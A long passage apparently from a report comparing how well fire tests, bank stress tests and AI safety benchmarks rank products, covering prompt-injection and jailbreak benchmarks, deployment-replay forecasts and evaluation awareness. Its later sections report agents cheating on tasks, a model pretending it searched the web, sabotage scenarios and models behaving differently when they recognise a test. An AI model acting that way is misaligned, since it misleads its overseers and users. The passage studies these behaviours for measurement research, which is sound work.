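One reason is that officials applying a building code have to make a decision, and the test gives them a number to base it on. AHFC's *ASTM E 84* quotes the 2006 International Building Code, which required officials to classify interior wall and ceiling finishes by this test. A builder could comply by looking up a product's class without seeing the caveat. An official who read it would learn that other factors matter, but would still have to approve or reject the wall, usually without results from a room fire test.

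Manufacturers also had little reason to emphasize the test's limits. Fire Engineering's *Construction Concerns* notes that they cite E84 more than any other flame-spread test, although it tests materials horizontally and was never meant to be the authority on vertical materials.

A clear warning can fail to reach the person who needs it. Orphanides describes a fire at an entertainment venue with a plastic roof on the Isle of Man. The manufacturer's information sheet indicated that the plastic was unsuitable for this use, but the fire safety officer did not know this. By then, Britain's Fire Research Station had tested more than 4,000 materials, but manufacturers had paid for the tests and users could not see the results.

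The caveat's wording was also weak because, like AILuminate's disclaimer, it did not warn against comparisons, and for foams the comparison misled people. A buyer who read the caveat carefully and used the index only to choose between foam and plywood would still have made the wrong choice.

ASTM International warns that materials that melt, drip or come apart get low indices that do not relate directly to those of materials that stay in place. This warning is more useful because it identifies which results to distrust. It would alert an inspector to polystyrene, but not to the polyurethane foam that Parker studied, which was still in place after the test, when it was cut into one-foot lengths and weighed.

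Officials had good reason to use the index for wood and plasterboard. It worked tolerably for these materials, which it was designed for, and without it they would have had little to go on beyond the manufacturers' assurances. That didn't justify extending the same limits to foams after room fires had shown the index's ranking to be wrong.

Passing a severe fire test is weak evidence of safety unless the pass mark is also demanding. Fire Engineering's *The Grenfell Tower Fire and Fire Safety Materials Testing* discusses an older American test that used a massive two-storey rig. It produced impressive flames, but the industry had shaped the pass criteria so that foams capable of sustaining a building fire might still pass. The United States later replaced it with a smaller, milder test. Debate about tests for outside walls resumed in 2017, when a fire spread through combustible cladding on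 the outside of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. ENR's *Do Tests for Combustible Exterior Building Walls Match Real Life Fire Intensity* reports that an American code committee then moved to require fire tests of walls with metal composite panels, even in buildings with sprinklers. Engineers were still debating whether the usual test was the right one.

### Bank stress tests

Bank supervisors also use severe scenarios, but they express the results as amounts of money. Each year the US Federal Reserve publishes a "severely adverse scenario", a hypothetical deep recession with high unemployment and falling property prices. It then estimates how much each large bank would lose and how much capital the bank would have left to absorb further losses. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

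The Federal Reserve states that its stress test scenario is not a forecast. This disclaimer is narrower than the one for the tunnel test, because the Federal Reserve still estimates the level of a bank's losses in a recession like the scenario. If such a recession happened, the bank's actual losses could contradict that estimate.

An earlier American stress test was wrong about firms' absolute safety. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed a large share of US mortgages, had to hold enough capital to survive a stress scenario set by their regulator. The regulator still classified both as adequately capitalised in mid-2008, but in September the government took control of them as their mortgage losses mounted. Two companies are too few to show whether such a test ranks firms correctly.

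Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had never taken the Federal Reserve's supervisory stress test because it had only recently grown large enough to be included. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When it sold some at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The main supervisory scenarios of 2022 and 2023 combined a recession with low or falling interest rates, so they would probably not have revealed this weakness even if the bank had been tested.

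An invented example shows how such a scenario affects a ranking. Banks X and Y each have 100 in assets and 10 in capital. In a recession, each bank loses 8% of its loans. Bond prices fall 6% for every percentage point that interest rates rise, and rise 6% for every point that rates fall.

| | Bank X | Bank Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 80 | 30 |
| Long-term bonds | 10 | 60 |
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Capital after a recession in which rates fall 2 points | 4.8 | 14.8 |
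| Capital after rates rise 3 points with no recession | 8.2 | −0.8 |

In the recession, Y looks much safer than X. When rates rise, Y is insolvent and X is hardly affected. A bank does not have to record the whole loss while it holds its bonds, but withdrawals can force it to sell them. A deeper recession would only increase Y's lead, because the danger to Y comes from rising rates.

### Order and level

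The fire tests provide clearer evidence than the bank stress tests about whether rankings carry over outside the test. The ranking held reasonably well among conventional wall materials but failed for some foams. The index was never a measure of the level of harm, although an official who accepted any Class A material was treating it as one. For banks, the stress tests got the level wrong for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Silicon Valley Bank had no supervisory result from which to check either ranking or level. The bank cases are poor evidence about stress tests in general because they are well known for having gone wrong.

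The fire tests and the bank stress tests may have failed for the same reason. Each held fixed a condition that mattered little for the usual products but a great deal for others. For foams, that condition was the heat coming from the rest of the room, and for banks with many long-term bonds, it was the direction of interest rates. Crash tests may have avoided a failure this large because cars are more alike than foam and plywood are.

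If so, evidence that a ranking carries over applies only to the kinds of product researchers have checked. The tunnel test had earned some trust with conventional materials, and builders extended that trust to foams. A safety benchmark that ranked chatbots correctly could similarly mislead buyers who used it to choose among autonomous agents. Researchers could check for this by running full-scale trials of a few agents alongside some chatbots, much like burning the foam and the plywood in the same room.

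## Comparisons between tests: whether AI safety benchmarks rank models alike

Full-scale trials of AI systems are rare, so researchers more often compare safety benchmarks. They run the same models on several benchmarks and calculate the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. A buyer can use one score in place of another if the correlation is high, but if it is low, the choice of benchmark may determine which model the buyer picks.

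Comparing how two tests rank models can't show which test is right, or whether either one predicts harm in use. The survey of six European countries' fire tests had the same limit. Agreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence that they are right, because benchmarks with the same flaw, such as a grader that mistakes a polite answer for a refusal, will produce similar rankings.

### Four tests of agent safety

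*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark in place of another. They ran up to 22 models from nine companies, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Models with usable scores |
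|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Judge whether records of agents at work are unsafe | 571 | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output | 300 | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Refuse harmful tasks that take several steps | 44 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Do office tasks while ignoring hidden instructions | 100 | 5 |

Five models are too few for a useful correlation, so the main comparison leaves out AgentDojo and covers the 18 models with scores on the other three benchmarks.

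R-Judge's official score turned out to have a flaw of its own. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records the model calls unsafe that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records it catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply p, the share of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p/(1 + p)

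In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to tell unsafe records from harmless ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but it caught only about 55% of the unsafe ones, and its F1 of 0.702 was barely higher than the program's. If 90% of a benchmark's records were unsafe, the program would score 0.947.

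The program has a balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on unsafe and harmless records, of 0.5, while o3-mini has 0.76. For most of their comparisons, Wang and colleagues used specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless. Specificity has the opposite weakness, because a program that always answers "harmless" gets a perfect score.

The table shows how five of the 18 models ranked on each benchmark, with 1 as the safest.

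| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| o3-mini | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Nova-Lite | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large | 18 | 9 | 14 |

A developer who used only AgentHarm would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which came last or next to last on the other two tests. The model's AgentHarm result may partly reflect limited ability. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, and on InjecAgent this model gave a usable answer to only 116 of the 300 items.

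The 18 models make 153 pairs, and the published scores put only about 46 of them (30%) in the same order on all three benchmarks. Three unrelated rankings would agree on 25%. Some choices between models still don't depend on which of the three benchmarks is used. For example, o3-mini beat Mistral-Large on all of them.

The choice of items in each test does not explain the disagreement. Random error in scores pulls a measured correlation towards zero, making it roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Wang and colleagues split each test's items into halves, compared the results, and obtained reliabilities of 0.99 for R-Judge specificity and 0.96 for AgentHarm. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.49. However, Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, so they could not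 measure how much scores vary between runs.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity was +0.02. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of −0.64 with only seven models. A plausible explanation for that earlier result was that models that refuse harmful tasks might be cautious in general, and so also label harmless records as dangerous.

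A sample of seven models can easily produce a false pattern. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Eighteen is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around the correlation of +0.02 runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, and narrowing it to 0.2 either side would take about 100 models. Leaving out one company's models moved the estimate to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39, depending on the company. These benchmarks therefore ordered these models differently, but the data don't rule out a moderate correlation among models in general.

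The closest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate test of 50 forbidden requests. Wang and colleagues put each request into three jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to keep a model from refusing. They then removed the part of each ranking that two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, could predict, and correlated what remained. The correlation across 19 models was +0.72.

Models from the same company tend to resemble one another, so Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole companies. The 95% interval for the correlation ran from +0.17 to +0.97. Two more models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, which is fairly safe, the correlation would have been +0.46 and the interval would have included zero.

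The agreement between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is convergent evidence, since both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Some of the agreement may arise because OpenAI models graded both tests. AgentHarm agreed much less with a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in staged scenarios (+0.13). It also showed no clear relationship with success at ordinary customer-service tasks (−0.23), but a study this small could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. These results give developers some reason to treat AgentHarm and the jailbreak test as substitutes when testing for harmful requests, but no comparable reason to use AgentHarm to predict the other behaviours.

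### The check on twelve newer models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) reported even less agreement between four benchmarks' rankings of twelve newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical constraints to reach a performance target. Kendall's W, a measure of overall agreement, is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the eleven models with scores on all four benchmarks, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

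Some models ranked safest on one benchmark and least safe on another. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on ODCV-Bench and on AgentHarm, where it completed 74% of the harmful tasks, but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

InjecAgent's scores weaken the result because they hardly separate the eleven models. Ten models resisted all 50 attacks and Grok 4.20 failed once, which leaves almost no ranking to compare with those from other tests.

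The AgentDojo scores are also puzzling because Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently followed every hidden instruction on AgentDojo but none on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result a real vulnerability, because the models ranked similarly across its different simulated workplaces. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the AgentDojo scale had been reversed by mistake, with resisted attacks counted as successful ones. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column would raise it to about 0.56, more than chance would normally produce. About half of that comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the worst on all four tests. Someone should check that column before anyone concludes that the tests' rankings are unrelated.

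### Whether the tests should agree at all

One objection to these studies is that the benchmarks test different behaviors, so there is no reason to expect them to rank models alike. For example, refusing to help a criminal is different from noticing an attacker's instructions in an email. Wang and colleagues accept this, and say that disagreement between their benchmarks does not make any of them invalid.

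The objection supports using each benchmark as a measure of one behaviour, but not reading one benchmark's score as a model's "safety", which is the use Wang and colleagues tested. If the behaviours are separate, a developer who reads a score that way needs to know which of them matters for the product.

The objection is also weaker when benchmarks are supposed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues grouped their 56 benchmarks by the property each one is meant to measure. They set aside four on which the leading models barely differed from the middling ones and four on which formatting problems had distorted the ranking. Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, consistently ranked models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety property often did not. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations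 near or below zero. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

Shared methods explained some of the agreement that did exist. Desai and colleagues estimated that having the same format (multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, or free answers graded by a language model) had an effect of 0.275 on the agreement between two benchmarks, about twice the effect of having the same subject (0.138). A benchmark's ranking for gender bias also resembled its own ranking for racial bias more than it resembled another benchmark's ranking for gender bias. A buyer who finds that two benchmarks agree should therefore check whether the agreement comes from shared methods.

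A label such as "bias" can cover several behaviours, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. But a buyer who sees only that label can't tell which kind of bias a score concerns. The researchers found the clearest separation between refusal and over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, as the designers of over-refusal tests expected.

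The number of messages in an attack can change how models rank. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, a technology company that sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. The models did not rank consistently across the two kinds of attack. Single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, but conversations succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 16.2% against Claude. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, conversations succeeded less often than single messages, at 30.9% compared with 64.9%. AILuminate uses only single messages, so a buyer whose users can continue a conversation with the chatbot should be wary of its ranking.

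### What an average hides

Leaderboard publishers often handle the variety of tests by averaging them. HELM Safety reports the mean of five datasets, four of which could plausibly measure how readily models refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues found that three of these four no longer separate current models, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%. Differences in refusal scores between models therefore come mostly from HarmBench, even though the mean appears to reflect several tests.

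HarmBench scores combine several tendencies. In the analysis with separate dimensions for direct, embedded and copyright requests, the direct and embedded dimensions had a correlation of 0.785 with each other, but correlations of only 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright dimension. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends largely on what a model memorised in training, rather than on whether it classifies a request as harmful. After they removed the copyright items, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions slightly (the error fell from 0.293 to 0.278).

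The mixture also affects comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same overall tendency to refuse, and still found 13 items on which one company's models passed significantly more often. When they matched models separately within each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. This suggests that a different mix of items could change which company ranks higher. It doesn't show that the two are equally safe, because the finer matching may have hidden some real differences between them.

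### The software around the model

These comparisons all treat a score as a property of the model, but companies usually deploy models inside a scaffold, software that supplies tools and divides up the work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both through direct requests and inside three scaffolds. Pooled across the benchmarks, 75.9% of answers to direct requests were safe. The share was 75.1% with a scaffold that alternates reasoning and actions, 75.0% with several cooperating agents, and 68.6% with "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers.

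*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the researcher's own account of the study, attributes most of the map-reduce effect to missing answer options. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the scaffold dropped the options when it split up the questions. Restoring them recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

Answer format affected scores even without a scaffold. On the bias benchmark BBQ, five models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time with multiple choice and 99.2% when they answered the same questions in their own words. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 8.4 percentage points to less than 2.5. Scores on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell by 9.2 points when the models answered in their own words, so the open format is not simply easier.

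Changes that matter to a ranking can cancel out in an average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that map-reduce had an average effect of only 0.4 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But Claude Opus fell from 49.0% non-sycophantic answers to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, which cut Claude Opus's lead from 38 points to 2.4.

The researcher also estimated how reliably an average over these benchmarks would rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.000, but with six models and four benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.752. The data can't rule out a fairly reliable average, so the account's conclusion that reporting each benchmark separately is "a mathematical necessity" is too strong.

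Larger studies of capability benchmarks show more clearly how scaffolds affect rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts by agents at tasks such as programming and web browsing, from 22 benchmarks. The reliability of the ranking was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves, depending on the benchmark. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the models' ranking by only about 0.10, because more tasks don't show how a model performs in another scaffold. A company that builds its own scaffold therefore learns less from a leaderboard than one that buys the complete system that was tested.

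Hardy and colleagues found that capability rankings become more reliable when the same number of tasks is spread over more benchmarks. Going from one benchmark to nine raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. In a simplified form of their model, the reliability of an average over n benchmarks is V/(V + E/n), where V is how much models differ consistently across benchmarks and E is how much their differences depend on the benchmark. Using nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 if V and E are equal, but adding benchmarks doesn't help if V is zero, because the reliability stays at zero. Safety rankings may be closer to the case where V is zero, since the three benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared showed little sign of ranking models in a common order.

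### Safety scores and general capability

An earlier worry was that safety benchmarks agreed with one another because they tracked general capability. In 2024, as Desai and colleagues recount, Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. They called the problem "safetywashing", because a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. A buyer who already knew which models were most capable would learn little from such a benchmark.

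In 2026, Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was negative, so more capable models did worse.

The relationship can also depend on the scoring rule. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.76 between MMLU and R-Judge's F1, but only +0.16 between MMLU and specificity on the same answers. F1 rises as a model catches more unsafe records, and more knowledgeable models tended to catch more. This is not necessarily a fault in the test, because an agent that can't recognise danger is unsafe however cautious it is. But developers should not treat a rise in F1 as evidence of greater caution.

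The correlation between knowledge and safety also changed with the set of models tested. Among 21 models, greater knowledge correlated with lower safety in the staged blackmail and leaking scenarios (−0.44), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models. For the jailbreak test, it rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Neither change was statistically clear. Models with similar knowledge scores still differed widely in safety. Among the more knowledgeable ones, safety scores on the jailbreak test ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Measuring capability is therefore a poor substitute for testing safety directly, even though some safety scores partly reflect capability.

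### A current leaderboard

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lets buyers see such differences among current models. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though not every model has been run on every benchmark. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Another measures how often hidden instructions take control of an agent.

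Different models lead the two tests. iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on hidden instructions, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. A buyer looking for an agent to write code without faking results would therefore start with a different company than a buyer looking for one to read email from strangers.

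The tests sometimes agree. Anthropic's models were near the top on both. Three recent models also ranked in the same order on cheating and on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, with GPT-6.2 Astra first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Gemini 4 Neon third. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, especially when two come from the same company.

The benchmarks may agree more about which models are weakest. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on hidden instructions, failing 94.3% of the time, and was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November competition for human attackers. Open-weight models from Nvidia and two other developers were also among the models that cheated most. Similarly, crash tests identified the worst cars more reliably than they ranked the rest. If the same is true of these benchmarks, a buyer could use several of them to rule out the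 same weak models, but would still have to decide which behaviour matters most before choosing among the leaders.

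## Comparisons with use: test scores against deployed models and trials with people

Checking whether a ranking holds in use requires counting failures in use, and the companies that run chatbots hold most of the records. OpenAI has published the nearest equivalent to the Swedish injury studies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from two kinds of test with the rates at which OpenAI's models later misbehaved in ChatGPT. One test replayed ordinary conversations, and the other used hard prompts that had already made a model misbehave, so the study also shows how well a severe test predicts those rates.

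### Replaying real conversations

The replay, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model, which is not yet public, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
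4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

Because the sample is random, each kind of situation appears about as often as users raise it. The result is therefore an estimate of the rate in use, which a severe test alone cannot provide.

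The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to inventing the output of a software tool. They registered their first forecasts before the release. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

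### How well the hard prompts ordered the models

When it released models, OpenAI already reported results on the hard prompts, which cover nine kinds of forbidden content. There were three successive upgrades between the four models, so a test had 27 chances to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance. Across all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

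Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No model produced extremist content on any hard prompt, so the prompts could not show whether extremism would rise or fall, although the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18 at each upgrade. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The two cases that account for this difference both involve help with violent wrongdoing. Counting ties as misses is fair to a buyer who needs a ranking, but the 54% figure makes the hard prompts look less informative than they were.

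The published figures also let readers compare all four models at once. For three of the nine categories, the table shows the share of hard prompts each model failed and its number of bad replies per 100,000 in use.

| Model | Hate: hard prompts | Hate: in use | Violent wrongdoing: hard prompts | Violent wrongdoing: in use | Self-harm: hard prompts | Self-harm: in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
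| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1.8% | 35.2 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

The rankings on hard prompts and in use agree on five of the six pairs of models for self-harm (Kendall's tau of 0.67), but on only one for violent wrongdoing (−0.67). For hate, tau is 0, even though failures on hard prompts and hateful replies in use rose or fell together at every upgrade. GPT-5.4 failed about half as many of these prompts as GPT-5, but produced hateful replies more than three times as often in use.

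Across all nine categories, the hard prompts ranked 29 of the 54 pairs correctly and 17 incorrectly, and tied on eight. They give some information about order, but a buyer who relied on them would often choose the wrong model.

Some of the disagreement may come from the outcomes measured in use. Several of the differences between models are tiny, such as 5.6 against 5.5 for self-harm. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Users' habits shift, and OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. The ranking of two deployed models can therefore depend on which weeks are counted.

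### Why a high correlation was not enough

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had an ordinary (not rank) correlation of 0.91. Most of this correlation comes from differences between the categories, so it is weaker evidence of predictive validity than it seems. GPT-5.4, for example, stated invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about five. Any forecast that reflects which kinds of misbehaviour are common will correlate highly with the real rates.

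A simple rival forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give this forecast nearly the same correlation as the replay (0.87 and 0.88). The registered test scored how probable each forecast made the observed counts, and the replay did no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that were more stable.

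The replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been more accurate.

To find the causes of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. In an invented example, the model misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 real replies, in 10 when replayed on its own conversations, and in 12 when replayed on its predecessor's. The threefold drop from 30 to 10 must come from the replay environment, because the conversations are of the same kind. Switching to the predecessor's conversations in the same environment raises the rate by a factor of 1.2, from 10 to 12. Together,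 the two errors make the forecast of 12 too low by a factor of 2.5.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. Errors from the environment also help explain why the replay predicted direction better than level. The researchers predicted direction by comparing one replayed rate with another, so an error that affected both models equally would cancel out.

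Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they act on may have changed. In a trial with coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original session, the code, and records of earlier tool use, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. That makes the replay realistic, but it doesn't show that a ranking of agents would hold in actual use.

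### What the study leaves open

All four models were successive releases from one developer. Buyers usually want to compare models from rival developers, which may differ more in style and training than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do. Larger differences might make the models easier to rank, or they might expose flaws in the test that affect similar models equally.

Outsiders could try using public conversations to compare rival models. The researchers repeated the replay with WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the replay still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. Nobody has yet checked such forecasts against another company's records.

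The hard prompts are also only one kind of severe test, and nine categories can't show how well AILuminate or HarmBench would have done. The outcome was an AI grader's verdict on a reply rather than harm to a person. If the grader misjudges a style of answer, it will make the same mistake before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate.

The replay also cannot substitute for severe tests, because a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping tests aimed at such rare failures.

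### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in deployment.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested on ordinary tests, real conversations and replayed conversations. A separate copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests, but also labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. Its judgements seemed to depend mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

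Besides asking the model to recognise tests, the researchers checked whether it thought about being tested unprompted in its written reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), it reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, with all three measures of awareness within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

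The hard prompts may have predicted poorly because they were chosen for causing failures, and so over-represent a few unusual kinds of failure. This explanation is more likely than awareness, which is probably not the main reason because the hard prompts also came from real users.

A case study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows why severe scenarios are especially easy to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models staged jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, each with a chance to sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged a few attempts, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms, so the researchers found no sabotage by any model.

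The team built its scenarios with Petri, but added tools and instructions copied from a real coding assistant. To test whether the staging was convincing, they ran ordinary coding tasks in it and asked Claude models to distinguish the results from records of real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Better staging had removed most of the clues in the environment, but the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios from the task itself, often because the stakes were unusually high.

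A designer can't easily remove that clue without making the scenario less severe. However, Souly and colleagues point out that the same tasks would probably look equally suspicious to a model in real use. A model that treats every emergency as a test will behave the same way in a real one, so its test result would still be informative. The result is misleading if the model can distinguish staged emergencies from real ones and behaves differently in each.

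### When awareness changes the order

Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of the test items, never fails those, and fails a share *f* of the rest. Its measured failure rate is then

measured rate = (1 − a) × f

If two models recognise the same share of items, both rates fall in the same proportion, so their scores are too good but their order is correct. The order becomes unreliable when one model recognises more items than the other.

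The UK figures show how large this effect could be. With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Suppose that both models would fail 10% of the items they took to be real and none of the items they suspected were tests. Sonnet's measured failure rate would be 6.4% and Opus's 8.3%, so Sonnet would rank first without being any safer. If Opus's true rate stayed at 10%, Sonnet would still rank first with any true rate below about 13%.

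This is close to a worst case, because the models often mentioned a test and then carried on as if the situation were real. Mentions are also hard to compare between companies. For example, GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the apparent setting directly by giving 35 open models the same 200 HarmBench requests with and without a statement about the setting. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% with an added statement that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% with an added statement that the situation was real.

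One model's compliance fell by 44.3 points under one of these wordings, enough to move it past many others in a ranking, whereas a shift of those five or six points in every model would have left the order unchanged. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised another model's compliance by 30.1 points. Large shifts were the exception, since only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording produced a statistically clear change.

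The models were slightly more cautious when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader, so these averages don't support a general claim that benchmark scores are optimistic, as Nayan and colleagues describe them. In a further experiment, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks succeeded less often when the change made the model treat prompts more like real use, and more often when the change was reversed. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may behave differently.

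Testers can't correct a ranking by deducting points from the models that are best at spotting tests, because those models tended to be the least affected by changes in wording (a rank correlation of −0.79 across these models). To learn whether the order holds, a tester has to run each model under both conditions and compare the two rankings. Scores also shift unevenly for reasons other than test awareness. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, splitting up the questions lowered the safety rate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 1 to 38 points depending on the model.

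### Trials with people

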